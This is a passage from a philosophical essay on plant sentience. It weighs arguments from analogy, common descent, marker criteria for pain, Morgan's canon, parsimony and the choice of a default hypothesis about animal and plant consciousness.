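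This approach starts from verbal report, but researchers can later overrule it, for example if they become convinced that a blindsight patient dimly saw after all. Birch's facilitation hypothesis is similar. He compares the cluster of abilities to the symptoms of a disease, which are evidence of it but do not guarantee it. He also argues that a critic who rejects even a full cluster with the right response to masking as evidence is objecting to the scientific study of consciousness in humans as well.

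That answer seems too quick, because Gutfreund can accept human reports and still doubt the extension to crows. Defenders of the natural-kind approach have a better reply, that the extension is a testable hypothesis. If the abilities did not occur together in animals, or if masking affected each of them differently, the case for a single underlying kind would weaken. But the approach cannot guarantee that the mechanism it finds is the one that matters for feeling, rather than one that only accompanies feeling in humans.

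It may also tell us little about plants for some time. Plants have shown none of Birch's three abilities, so researchers have no cluster to test. If neuroscientists discovered the mechanism that links these abilities in animals, they could look for it in plants, however the plants behaved.

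## The argument from analogy with humans and animals

Until someone finds the mechanism behind felt experience, researchers have to judge other creatures by how closely they resemble us. People judge one another similarly. John Stuart Mill gave the classic account of this in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). He argued that in our own case we regularly find that something happens to the body, a feeling follows, and the feeling leads to an outward act. A man burns his hand, feels pain and cries out. When someone else burns a hand, we observe the burn and the cry but not the pain. Since the burn and the cry are the same as in our own case, Mill inferred that the other person feels pain too.

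Mill's argument is weak because he generalised from a single case, his own. Someone who opens one locker and finds a bicycle helmet has little reason to think that the other lockers hold helmets, even if all the doors look alike. Mill had felt thousands of pains, but he could learn from them only that the connection was reliable in him.

The same problem arises with animals. People can tell each other about their experiences, so the evidence covers a great many individuals, but they all belong to one species. Branding, in *Can a marker approach exclude?*, discusses a version of this problem from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Suppose that consciousness in humans turns out to depend on three features of the brain, and that a snail has three similar but not identical features. We can't tell from human evidence whether they are similar enough for the snail to be conscious. Branding compares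 this to studying only corkscrews and concluding that a bottle opener needs a screw. We could correct that mistake by opening a bottle with a device that pumps air under the cork. We have no such test for the snail, because we would need a general theory of consciousness to tell which animals are conscious, and we would need to know which animals are conscious to build the theory.

### Best explanation and common descent

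One way to repair Mill's argument is to ask what best explains others' behaviour. The philosopher Kristin Andrews, whom Branding quotes, says that we see mind in others "when having mind is the best explanation for what the individual does". This works very well for people. A neighbour has a brain much like ours, which grew in the same way, and she talks about headaches, dreams and the taste of coffee. Her talk provides much of the evidence, because many mechanisms without feeling could produce a wince, but it is much harder to see why people without feelings would have invented such detailed descriptions of them.

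The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a different way to repair the argument in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000). If two species inherited a behaviour from a common ancestor, they probably inherited whatever produces it as well. So if feeling helps produce the behaviour in one species, it probably does in the other. The alternative requires an extra evolutionary change, in which one cause replaced another while the behaviour stayed the same.

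A simple model shows how far this goes. Let *s* be the probability that we and another species both inherited the mechanism behind some behaviour from a common ancestor, and suppose that in us the mechanism involves feeling. Let *q* be the probability that a mechanism which evolved separately would involve feeling too. Then

P(the other species feels) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

If *q* is 0.1, a close relative with an *s* of 0.95 gets a probability of about 0.96. A distant one with an *s* of 0.2 gets 0.28, and a species that inherited nothing relevant gets 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As relatedness falls, the probability approaches *q*, and common descent provides no evidence about *q*.

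### From apes to plants

Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived roughly six or seven million years ago, and their brains resemble ours region by region. A chimpanzee that cradles an injured hand can't describe its pain, but otherwise shared ancestry and similar brains support the inference that it is in pain almost as well as they do for a human stranger.

The common ancestor of humans and fish lived more than 400 million years ago and already had a brain, though not a neocortex. Browning and Birch describe experiments in which Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues injected rainbow trout with acetic acid. The trout breathed faster, rubbed their lips on the walls and floor of the tank, ate less and were less wary of unfamiliar objects. Morphine greatly reduced these effects. The loss of wariness is the most interesting effect, because a pain that took up the trout's attention would explain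 it and a reflex at the lips would not. But most of these tests used trout and zebrafish, which belong to one large group of bony fishes. Lampreys and sharks are only distant relatives of that group, so even generalising from trout to all fish relies on an argument from relatedness.

Insects and vertebrates last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, and it was probably a small, worm-like animal with at most a simple nervous system. Common descent accounts for the nerve cells in both groups, but a bumblebee's way of weighing sugar against heat very likely evolved separately from ours. That leaves the argument from best explanation, for which insect behaviour gives mixed evidence. Some insects go on feeding and mating after severe injuries, which looks quite unlike the behaviour of an animal in pain. Injured honeybees did not choose to take morphine, although there is no particular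 reason to expect morphine to work as a painkiller in insects. On the other hand, honeybees become "pessimistic" after being shaken, treating an ambiguous cue as if it signalled something bad, and bees become "optimistic" after an unexpected taste of sugar. In vertebrates, researchers usually take such shifts as signs of a felt mood.

The last common ancestor of plants and people was a single cell that lived well over a billion years ago. Both may have inherited ion channels and relatives of the glutamate receptor from it, but neither inherited a way of learning by association or of coordinating a large body. So Sober's argument supports feeling in plants only if that cell already felt something, as Reber claims in his theory of cell consciousness and his critics deny. Calvo observed that bats, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of creatures with an alien kind of experience, are at least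 mammals, and that "if there are aliens around us, these are plants!" He was defending the idea that plants might have experiences, but the difference he pointed out also weakens the analogy between plants and humans.

In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis compared the tip of a root to the brain of a lower animal, but acknowledged that plants have no nerves or central nervous system. According to *Plant cognition after Darwin*, Charles thought only analogy backed by common descent could justify attributing consciousness to anything other than humans. Because plants have no nerves, the analogy with them rested on behaviour alone.

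Stevan Harnad argues in *Plant Sentience and the Precautionary Principle* that behaviour gives very little support for plant sentience. Robots already do a great deal without feeling, and he thinks it almost trivial to design a model that does what plants do. This is true of the flytrap's "counting" but not of the vine *Boquila*, since nobody has a working model of how its leaves come to resemble its host's. Feeling wouldn't explain the resemblance either, because a vine that felt its host's presence would still need some way of copying the leaves.

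Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, makes a different case against plant sentience. It argues that the human brain uses up to 20% of the body's energy, partly for consciousness, and that using energy this way would be a waste in a creature that cannot move. The argument depends on two assumptions: that experience would take as much energy in a plant as in a brain, and that only animals that move could make use of it. Proponents of plant sentience reject both.

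### Tye's rule and its exceptions

The philosopher Michael Tye avoids questions of ancestry by starting from a rule that Isaac Newton laid down for natural science: like effects have like causes, unless there is reason to think otherwise. People guard an injured limb because it hurts. If a crab guards an injured limb, we should conclude that it hurts the crab too, unless we know something about crabs that defeats the conclusion. (Morgan's canon, the psychologists' rule of preferring the simpler explanation, pulls the other way.)

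Tye's rule needs no theory of consciousness, but much depends on what counts as an exception under "unless". Branding retells one of his examples, in which a man called Bob lives an ordinary human life and is found after his death to have had no brain. This discovery would make most people doubt that Bob ever felt anything. Tye thinks the nematode worm is a real case of the same kind, because its behaviour is quite sophisticated but it has only about 300 neurons.

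How do we tell which discoveries defeat the argument from analogy? Sceptics argue that fishes are not sentient because they lack a neocortex, an argument its critics have nicknamed "no cortex, no cry". The usual reply is that feeling is multiply realisable, meaning that quite different structures could produce it. Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, had the same thought about plants in 1848, when he asked why only nerves should be able to carry mental activity.

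If that answer were enough by itself, it would justify the inference in every case, including that of Michel's paramecium, which might realise pain in some way nobody has discovered. Almost everyone who argues that fish feel pain would reject that suggestion, so they need to explain why lacking a nervous system blocks the inference when lacking a neocortex does not.

Evidence from humans offers one possible explanation. According to Branding, Birch thinks Tye's examples rest on the principle that we can excuse a missing structure if some people have conscious experience without it. Children born without most of their cortex might then give us reason to excuse its absence in fish, although Key and colleagues dispute how much these children feel. But this test could never excuse a missing nervous system, because a person could not live without one. Plants would therefore fail the test whether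 or not they felt anything. Birch also objects that if we knew which structures human experience can do without, we would know enough to apply a theory and would not need the analogy.

A promising way to judge whether a missing structure matters is to ask what it does. *Plant cognition after Darwin* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says that nervous systems provide interactions between cells that are "fast, targeted, and directional". The neocortex is one place where such interactions happen, but a fish has others. Its receptors for harmful stimuli connect to the telencephalon, the front part of its brain, which combines information from several sources and so could serve the same function. A paramecium has no comparable structure. When it bumps into something, calcium flows into the cell and its hairs beat in reverse. It has no nervous system, which rules out every way of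 producing experience that anyone has good evidence for, whereas lacking a neocortex rules out only one.

This justifies treating the two absences differently, but only as a matter of degree. It also assumes that the functions of nervous systems are what matter for experience. Andrews objects that anyone who makes a central nervous system necessary for consciousness is relying on theories about what consciousness is for and what kind of body can achieve it. She has a good case against treating the absence of one as proof that an organism lacks experience. But her objection doesn't undermine the more modest claim that the analogy weakens with each function known to accompany human experience that an organism has no apparent means of performing.

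Researchers disagree about where the analogy with humans fails. *The edge of sentience in animals* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2024), a blog post on Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*, describes how Birch ranks the main scientific positions by the anatomy they require for sentience. The strictest requires a primate brain, the next requires a mammalian neocortex, and the rest are more permissive.

A successful theory of human consciousness might not settle which animals are conscious. Browning and Birch take global workspace theory as an example. The network that broadcasts information in the human brain depends on the neocortex, so no fish or bee has exactly that network. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the theory, would not be surprised to find a similar one in all mammals and in many birds and fish. But the theory doesn't specify how similar a network must be to make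 an animal conscious. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concludes that there is no fact of the matter about which animals are conscious, and that we should stop asking. Browning and Birch would rather look for new methods. Evan Thompson, in *Could all life be sentient*, finds no conclusive case either for sentience in all living things or for restricting it to animals.

### How one analogy became a list

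A single resemblance is easy to explain away, so researchers began to collect them. Andrews has described how this practice can grow out of everyday recognition, and Branding illustrates it with an imaginary example. Suppose we see others as having minds only if they have human-like facial expressions, which picks out humans and other primates. Researchers then look for what else these animals share and find, say, a prefrontal cortex. That becomes a second marker, which brings in the other mammals. A platypus that had the cortex but few of the other features would be a weaker candidate than a monkey.

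If we recognise minds mainly in creatures that move and grimace as we do, the markers we find may miss minds of other kinds, just as a computer program that learned to recognise flowers from yellow daffodils might reject a purple pansy. Andrews accepts that we may fail to notice the meaningful patterns in fish, spiders, bees and whales, and she concludes that the tests can reveal sentience but cannot rule it out. Crump and colleagues hold instead that sentience is unlikely if good research shows that most of the markers are absent.

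If having a marker raises the probability of sentience, lacking it must lower that probability, because the starting probability is a weighted average of the two. But the reduction can be tiny. Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of being sentient, and that 1% of sentient species and no insentient species can speak. Hearing the animal speak would make its sentience certain, while learning that it cannot speak would lower the probability only to 49.7%. A missing marker is stronger evidence against sentience the more we would expect a sentient creature of that kind to have it. For example, failure to tend a wound is stronger evidence in a crab, which has claws to do it with, than in a clam or an oak.

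The most widely discussed list is still the eight criteria for pain that Crump and colleagues drew up, partly to inform animal welfare law. The table lists them beside the closest findings in plants.

| Criterion | What the animal has to show | Nearest finding in plants |
|---|---|---|
| Nociception | Receptors for harmful stimuli | Damaged cells set off a wound signal |
| Sensory integration | Brain regions that combine information from different senses | No brain; proponents suggest the vascular system or the root tip |
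| Integrated nociception | Pathways from the receptors to those regions | Wound signals spread to other leaves but to no known centre |
| Analgesia | Painkillers, or the body's own equivalents, change its response to harm | Ether stops wound signals from spreading, but affects cells of every kind |
| Motivational trade-offs | It weighs harm against reward | Leaf pores balance water loss against carbon dioxide, responding directly to each signal |
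| Flexible self-protection | It protects an injury in ways that suit the injury, such as tending it | Damaged and undamaged leaves switch on chemical defences |
| Associative learning | It learns by association to avoid harm | One positive study of peas, which another laboratory could not replicate |
| Analgesia preference | It shows that it values a painkiller when injured | Nothing comparable |

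To grade the evidence, the researchers first decide how confident they are that the animal meets or fails each criterion. "Very high confidence" means that the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt about that criterion. They then count the criteria they have high or very high confidence that the animal meets. True crabs meet five. Lobsters and crayfish meet three, as does the group that includes hermit crabs, although the best-known experiment on trade-offs used hermit crabs. A low count can reflect a lack of research as well as what the animal cannot do. Most of the roughly 15,000 decapod species have never been studied in this way.

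A count also doesn't show how far the criteria overlap. Suppose that each of five signs is twice as likely in a sentient animal as in an insentient one. If the signs are independent, finding all five is 32 times as likely in a sentient animal (2⁵). If a single underlying cause, such as a large, centralised brain, always produces all five, finding them together is only twice as likely. In their reply to commentators, Crump and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are not fully independent, and call the grades a rule of thumb that people may depart from if they give a reason.

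Patrick Butlin and, separately, Key and Brown objected that the evidence links these criteria to sentience only in humans, and that a nonconscious animal might have evolved its own way of meeting any one of them. Crump and colleagues agree, but reply that an animal is less likely to have evolved ways of meeting all of them without sentience. They also know of no evidence that people can do some things on the list unconsciously, including weighing a risk of injury against a reward and tending a wound flexibly. If crabs were like people acting unconsciously, as Dawkins suggests they might be, they should not have these abilities.

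That reply is weaker than it looks, because nobody seems to have tested whether people can make such trade-offs without feeling the harm. But Dawkins's suggestion also has a gap. Godfrey-Smith points out that the experiments on unconscious abilities all used people who were awake and conscious of something. They show that a conscious person can do a good deal unconsciously, but they are not evidence that someone could do everything unconsciously at once.

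### The charge of a double standard

Rouleau and Levin complain that researchers accept behaviour associated with human experience as evidence about animals but not about plants. Calvo and Segundo-Ortin make the same charge in their closing reply. They also discuss the opposite mistakes of treating plants like people or animals, which they call anthropomorphising and zoomorphising.

The charge has some historical support. Carls-Diamante (2023), in *Plant sentience: Bias and promise*, points out that people once assumed infants and animals could not feel, before anyone had the technology to measure the relevant behaviour and brain activity. She recommends examining the reasons for doubt about plants as carefully as the evidence for sentience. But she thinks nobody has yet found stable similarities between plants and animals on which to build an analogy, so both affirming and denying that plants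 feel are highly speculative.

Critics first answer that the behaviours are not the same. Ten Cate argues that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo identify cognition by its benefits. If he is right, plants and animals may both be described as making a "choice" without sharing an ability, because quite different mechanisms can bring the same benefit. He similarly objects that plants produce vibrations and respond to them, but nobody has shown that they use them to communicate. Correia-Caeiro and Liebal (2023) also question the comparison with animal communication. The most popular example of this comparison is the claim that Douglas firs recognise their own seedlings and send them nutrients through networks of fungi. According to *Plant cognition after Darwin*, other scientists dispute the evidence for these networks and think it is wrong to describe trees as caring for their offspring.

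The second answer is that critics apply the standard to animals too. Brown and Birch discount the growth of finch chicks and the parasitoid wasp's rule for leaving a patch, and other researchers give little weight to conditioning in a sea hare or a rat's severed spinal cord. In each case, a simple mechanism would be enough to produce the behaviour.

Birch gives the third answer, which is that behaviour is not the only evidence of sentience in animals. In octopuses, researchers have clearly demonstrated pain markers first developed for mammals, and have identified brain structures that could plausibly support sentience. Browning and Birch report that octopuses have receptors for harmful stimuli that connect to the central nervous system. Octopuses also groom an injured arm, and when injured they prefer a chamber where they have received a painkiller. Researchers have yet to trace the connection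 to the vertical lobe, a large integrating region of the brain. Even so, both anatomy and several kinds of behaviour provide evidence of sentience. Robinson and colleagues dispute the comparison between plant signalling and a nervous system.

The tests are still somewhat biased against plants, because two of the eight criteria concern brain regions and a third, on painkillers, is hard to apply to anything without nerves. But even if plants could never meet these three, meeting the other five would count as "strong evidence" under the published grades, so the list doesn't rule plants out. Plants score badly because nobody has shown that they tend injuries, seek painkillers or reliably learn by association. Experimenters could in principle look for plant versions of all three.

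Plants resemble animals quite closely at the level of cells. They share ion channels and several signalling chemicals, and damage in one place leads to a response in another. This resemblance is a poor guide to feeling, since the same machinery is also at work in organs like the liver. Plant behaviour is loosely similar to animal behaviour, since plants adjust to several needs at once. The analogy fails at the stage between cells and behaviour. Researchers have identified structures in animals that combine signals, store what the animal has learned and use both to choose an action. Proponents of plant sentience have suggested where a plant might do this but haven't shown that it happens.

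### When a plant passes the test

Branding quotes an old argument recorded by the Tibetan philosopher Gendun Chopel, who died in 1951. Some people said trees must be sentient because they fold their leaves at night. Buddhist scholars replied that leather must then be sentient too, because it shrinks near a fire. Chopel was less sure the reply would work for a Venus flytrap.

Dung (2023), in *From animal to plant sentience*, turns this into a general dilemma. He judges that the plant behaviours Segundo-Ortin and Calvo review fall short of the standards usually applied to animals. But if plants did show some of the indicators of sentience, it would be unclear whether to conclude that plants are sentient or that the indicators are inadequate.

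If plants have a marker that is supposed to guarantee sentience, we can conclude either that plants are sentient or that the marker doesn't guarantee sentience, depending on whether we are surer of the marker or of the insentience of plants. Researchers have already faced this choice with nematodes. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine calculated that they meet three of the eight criteria, which would make the evidence for their sentience "substantial", and took this as a fault in the grading. Andrews took the nematodes' performance as a reason to think that worms may be sentient.

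A marker can also be reliable for one kind of organism and unreliable for another. A wagging tail usually means that a dog is friendly, but in a cat it is more often a sign of irritation. Similarly, trade-offs might indicate feeling in animals with brains but not in organisms without them. This position is reasonable if there is independent reason to expect the difference, such as a known mechanism in the leaf's pores that responds directly to light and drought. Without such a reason, anyone who holds it is simply assuming that plants don't feel.

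Rejecting a marker has a cost, because the same marker may be part of the case for crabs and bees. Gutfreund, who doubts the whole science of animal consciousness, accepts the cost in full. That would be reasonable if plants passed the best tests. In fact, the tests that plants pass, or might pass, are the ones that already looked weak:

- Mimosas habituate, but so do slime moulds.
- Leaf pores balance two needs, but nematodes do something similar with three neurons.
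- Ether disables a flytrap, but critics of the analgesia criterion had already noted that opiates change how nematodes respond to harm.
- If peas can be shown to learn as Gagliano and colleagues reported, they will have matched a sea hare.

If we discarded these tests, or gave them much less weight, we would still have the evidence from bees that return to a remembered colour and from octopuses that prefer the place where a painkiller took effect. Plants are a useful check on the list of markers. If a simple, well-understood mechanism produces a marker in one organism, that marker deserves less weight in other organisms, unless a richer mechanism produces it there.

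If critics throw out every marker as soon as a plant passes it, no result could ever count in favour of plant sentience, and proponents would be right to complain. Critics can avoid this by choosing between Dung's alternatives before the experiment. Mallatt and colleagues have partly done so by naming the signs of consciousness they would accept, including planning without a sensory trail. If a climbing shoot planned in this way, they could still ask for a replication or look for a cue that the experimenters had missed. But if the result survived these checks, they could not dismiss it just because it came from a plant, unless they were also prepared to discount the evidence from the jumping spider.

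## Parsimony and the choice of a default hypothesis

Critics of plant sentience can offer several other explanations for most plant behaviour, though they would have few if a climbing shoot planned its route without a trail to follow. A signal that rises with each touch and then fades would account for the flytrap's "counting", whether or not the plant felt anything. When several explanations fit, critics prefer the simplest. Mallatt and colleagues complain that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo did not adopt the most parsimonious explanations, and Bennett holds that we can understand how plants behave without invoking sentience. Terrill and Veit point out that sceptics about animal sentience use the same argument.

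Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is roughly the principle that if two theories explain the facts equally well, we should prefer the simpler one. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Ockham's Razor* describes a family of principles that share this name. Psychologists have used the razor to criticise both anthropomorphism and the opposite mistake of denying animals what they share with us.

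### Simpler in what respect?

In a dispute about chimpanzees, both sides claimed to have the simpler explanation. Low-ranking chimpanzees tend to go for food that a dominant rival cannot see. One explanation is that they form beliefs about what the rival sees and knows. *Snipping or Editing?* recounts that Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that beliefs about the rival's behaviour would be enough, so the explanation can leave out beliefs about its mind. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued that understanding other minds is the simpler explanation, because that one ability would account for all the experiments, while reading behaviour alone would require a separate rule for almost every result.

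Proponents of plant sentience could try Tomasello and Call's reply. Their critics explain the flytrap by a fading signal, leaf pores by swelling guard cells and root foraging by a growth curve, and proponents could argue that sentience covers all three. But the critics are right on this point, because a single explanation is an advantage only if it replaces the separate ones. Supposing that the flytrap feels each touch doesn't explain why it closes after a particular number of touches. We would still need the fading signal, so sentience would be an extra assumption.

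Sober distinguishes a razor of silence, which removes an unneeded item from an explanation, from a razor of denial, which concludes that the item doesn't exist. A complete physiological account of the flytrap would justify only the razor of silence. As with the worm's circuit for trade-offs, the behaviour would no longer count as evidence of feeling, but this would not show that the plant feels nothing.

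### Morgan's canon

Researchers who study animal minds have their own version of the rule, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* in 1894. Under his rule, we may never explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". Most researchers now treat this as Occam's razor applied to animals, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Morgan's canon*, which cites a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists.

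Morgan himself rejected that reading. He agreed with critics that it is often simpler to suppose an animal reasoned than to trace its action to a complicated history of practical experience, but replied that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of truth. Divine creation is a simpler explanation of living things than evolution, and a sudden crack in the earth's crust is a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than a river wearing away rock for ages.

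Statisticians have good reason to prefer a model with fewer adjustable quantities, because each extra one gives the model more room to fit noise in the data. But Morgan's canon, as Sober notes in *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, concerns the *kinds* of quantity a model uses. It would favour an explanation with six lower processes over one with a single higher process, so the statistical argument does not automatically support it.

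Morgan's own argument was evolutionary. Higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so any given species may be at a stage where the higher ones have not appeared, and researchers should not assume that they have. He added that the canon does not rule out a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. Philosophers have generally thought the argument fatally flawed, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think it is a good one, given two of his assumptions:

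1. A species that has a higher faculty must also have the lower one.
2. A new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.

If the lower faculty were enough for everything the animal does, the higher one would have given the animal's ancestors no advantage, so it probably would not have evolved.

Morgan's ranking of mental faculties doesn't clearly apply to plants, because the critics' explanation of the flytrap involves no mental faculty. It is also not obvious that feeling ranks high on his scale, since a dim sensation of light might be the lowest thing on it. The second assumption is more useful to the critics. If salts and voltages can do everything a plant needs, feeling would have brought no advantage. However, this assumes that evolution would have had to add feeling to the machinery, whereas in people feeling seems to come with certain brain processes. The argument therefore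 works only if plant machinery involves no feeling. That is plausible for a pair of guard cells, but not because the explanation is simpler.

Morgan was more cautious about organisms very unlike us than his reputation suggests. He imagined a chronometer (a precision watch) that could take other timepieces apart. It would be confident about the inner life of other chronometers, but it would refuse to give a definite opinion about a kitchen clock driven by weights and a pendulum, because the clock's mechanism is so different from its own. Morgan thought insects were like the kitchen clock, and he confined his book to the higher vertebrates. His principles probably implied the same caution about plants such as oaks.

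### Counting evolutionary changes

Sober's argument from common descent relies on another kind of simplicity, based on how few evolutionary changes a hypothesis requires. This can favour attributing more mental processes to an animal. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, so fewer changes may be needed if they share one of our complex abilities than if only we have it.

A small family tree shows how the counting works for fish and plants. In the tree below, each pair of brackets encloses a group with a common ancestor:

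(peas, (fungi, (sponges, (trout, people))))

Suppose that people and trout inherited their way of responding to injury from their last common ancestor, that earlier animals had nothing like it, and that the mechanism in people involves feeling. If it also involves feeling in trout, one change is enough, because the felt mechanism evolved once and both lineages kept it. If the trout mechanism is unfelt, there must have been a second change, in which either the ancestors of trout lost the feeling or our own ancestors added it.

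Suppose that peas learn by association, but that fungi and sponges do not and the earliest cells did not. Fungi and sponges are more closely related to us than peas are. If people and peas inherited this ability from a common ancestor, it must have evolved once and then disappeared twice, in fungi and in sponges. If it evolved separately in plants and animals, there were only two changes instead of three.

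| Comparison | History | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| People and trout | A felt mechanism evolved once, and both kept it | 1 |
| People and trout | A mechanism evolved once, then one lineage gained or lost feeling | 2 |
| People and peas | A felt mechanism evolved once, then fungi and sponges lost it | 3 |
| People and peas | Mechanisms evolved separately, with feeling in both | 2 |
| People and peas | Mechanisms evolved separately, with feeling only in people | 2 |

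For trout, the count favours the hypothesis that they feel. For peas, the last two rows tie, so once we accept separate origins, the count gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis about whether they feel.

Counting evolutionary changes gives only modest support for sentience in fish. It treats every change as equally likely, and a sceptic will say that the growth of the neocortex could have added feeling. It also assumes that people and trout inherited the response from a common ancestor. If each evolved it separately, their case would resemble that of the peas. In *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* (2016), Dacey notes that philosophers and psychologists make many seemingly incompatible claims about simplicity, with no systematic way to decide between them when they conflict. Sober, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, holds that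 parsimony bears on plausibility only against the background assumptions of a particular problem. Critics of plant sentience who argue that physiology is the simpler explanation therefore need to state what they assume plant mechanisms can do.

### Two meanings of "null hypothesis"

Some critics also claim that insentience is the null hypothesis and that the other side must refute it. The term "null hypothesis" and its authority both come from statistics.

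Crows drop nuts onto roads and eat them once they crack. To test whether crows use cars as nutcrackers, a researcher might compare how often they drop nuts when a car is approaching and when the road is empty. The statistical null hypothesis is that cars make no difference, and that any difference in the counts comes from other things, such as the time of day or the number of nut trees nearby. The researcher must reject this hypothesis before claiming that cars matter, because the counts would vary even if cars had no effect. A statistical test estimates how often a difference this large would turn up in that case.

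Researchers also use "null hypothesis" for claims such as "this animal is not conscious" or "this is only associative learning". These are substantive claims about what is happening inside an animal. They do not predict how much the data should vary, so no test statistic applies to them. The philosophers William Bausman and Marta Halina call them pseudo-nulls. In *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo prefers "default hypothesis", meaning a view we hold until the evidence overturns it.

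Confusing the two makes scepticism very hard to dislodge. Take Elwood and Appel's experiment on hermit crabs:

- The statistical null hypothesis was that the kind of shell makes no difference to the voltage at which a crab leaves. The data counted against it, because crabs left the poorer shells at a lower voltage.
- The substantive hypothesis that crabs feel nothing survived, because an unfelt mechanism could also make a crab leave a poor shell sooner.
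- If the crabs had left both kinds of shell at the same voltage, many readers would have counted that in favour of insentience.

Someone who calls both hypotheses "the null" may think that insentience has passed a test, even though no result of this experiment could have refuted it. Negative results would seem to support insentience, and positive results would not count against it. Failing to reject even a statistical null hypothesis does not show that it is true. Andrews and her fellow philosopher Brian Huss conclude that the sceptic must explain why the sceptical hypothesis is the proper null.

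### Reasons for assuming insentience

One reason sceptics have for making insentience the default is that it guards against people's habit of seeing minds too readily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly all the viewers described it in human terms, such as chasing and fighting. Defenders of animal consciousness reply that people also have the opposite habit of exaggerating how special humans are.

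*Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) is a dialogue between a believer, a sceptic and a moderate. The sceptic appeals to the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel's rule that science should explain things only by causes already known to exist and to be capable of producing the effect. In daily life we can infer odd shoes from odd footprints in the snow, but if scientists reasoned this way freely, they could invent a cause for anything. Darwin followed the rule by showing what selective breeding can do before he used selection to explain the origin of species. The sceptic argues that nobody has independently shown that conscious states can produce animal behaviour.

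The moderate replies that we know from our own case that feelings affect decisions. Someone who returns to a museum because they enjoyed the last visit knows that the enjoyment affected the decision. The sceptic wants to exclude such first-person evidence from science, but the moderate thinks this would discard too much evidence.

If the moderate is right, feeling is an acceptable explanation for learning and choice in animals, because it plays a part in ours. The reply gives much less support to the case for feeling in plants, because plants do most things by growing, and feeling does not seem to guide our growth. First-person evidence would make feeling a credible cause of what plants do only if they made decisions more as we do.

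A third argument is that associative learning is so widespread that researchers should assume it before anything more complex. Irina Mikhalevich objects that this may be circular. If researchers classify every ambiguous case as associative learning, it will look more widespread than it is, so they cannot use its apparent frequency to justify the classification.

### Andrews's trilemma

Andrews recommends the opposite assumption, that all animals are conscious. Her argument begins with the nematode worm. She takes the eight criteria for pain and finds good evidence that the worm meets four of them: it has receptors for harmful stimuli, regions of its tiny brain that integrate information, responses to heat that change with morphine, and associative learning. Quaid (2025), in *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, gives her reasoning. She is willing to leave out the worm's trade-offs,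 which may be no more than one reflex inhibiting another, because three criteria are already enough for "substantial evidence". But many researchers presume that worms are not conscious. Andrews (2024), in *All animals are conscious*, says that this leaves three options:

1. Accept that the worms are conscious.
2. Reject the particular markers that they meet.
3. Stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.

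Andrews chooses the third. In her view, nobody can say which animals are conscious without a secure theory of consciousness, and researchers will reach one sooner if they assume that all animals are conscious and study *how* they are. This is a working assumption, and on her website she allows that further study might show that some species are not conscious. Her approach has a precedent in the work of Francis Crick and Christof Koch. According to Closer To Truth's *Andrews's Consciousness Without Complex Brains*, they helped to make the study of consciousness a science by supposing, without waiting for proof, that higher mammals have some of its essential features.

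The trilemma is a serious problem for anyone who treats a score on the list of markers as settling whether an animal is sentient, but less so for people who use markers only to adjust probabilities. They can keep a marker and give it less weight when a simple circuit produces it, as Brown and Birch do with the worm's trade-offs. Even "substantial evidence" may leave a claim unlikely if it was very unlikely to begin with.

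It is also unclear how the assumption would produce a theory. To find out what makes a process conscious, researchers need to compare cases with consciousness to cases without it. Crick and Koch could look for this contrast within a single monkey, by comparing stimuli it seemed to see with stimuli it seemed to miss. A sponge has no neurons and no known contrast of this kind. If researchers treated its consciousness as a fact to be explained, their theory would have to count something in sponges as sufficient for consciousness, and applying the theory to sponges would only return the assumption. Andrews can avoid this circularity by using the assumption only to choose what to study, not as data, but then it contributes less to the theory.

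Other readers want her to go further. One reply to Quaid's summary proposes dropping the question of which animals are conscious and instead describing how similar each creature's mental life is to ours. But being similar to us is not the same as being able to feel, and a creature quite unlike us might suffer a great deal.

### The best-supported hypothesis, or no default

According to Sebo, Mikhalevich would choose the hypothesis with the best evidence as the default. The default could then differ between species. It would be sentience for a newly discovered monkey, because we know so much about other monkeys, and probably insentience for a newly discovered moss. This avoids a blanket bias in either direction, but people who disagree about the evidence will also disagree about the default, so the default cannot settle their dispute.

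Mike Dacey argues for having no default, a position he calls evidentialism. On this view, if the evidence gives no reason to prefer one explanation of an animal's behaviour to another, we should endorse neither, regardless of which is "higher". Sober has argued similarly that wrongly affirming a mental state and wrongly denying one are both errors, and that we don't need a rule that favours one over the other.

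Evidentialists can consider one hypothesis about plant sentience more credible before anyone tests a particular plant, because everything we know about nervous systems, anaesthetics and unfelt learning is evidence. But they cannot defend a hypothesis just by pointing out that the other side has failed to prove its case. Sceptics need reasons to doubt that plants feel, just as proponents need reasons to believe it. In practice, this may not differ much from Mikhalevich's view. She also asks for evidence, though she would let the leading hypothesis stand as a provisional answer.

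### Should plant sentience be the default?

Terrill and Veit report that Tilo Henning and Moritz Mittelbach have proposed sentience as the null hypothesis for plants, on the grounds that plants anticipate, make decisions and behave in complex ways. Henning and Mittelbach argued in a commentary on Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's article that several lines of evidence make plant sentience difficult to deny. Their own example is the Loasaceae, a family of flowering plants whose stamens move in complex patterns that evolved together with specialised pollinators.

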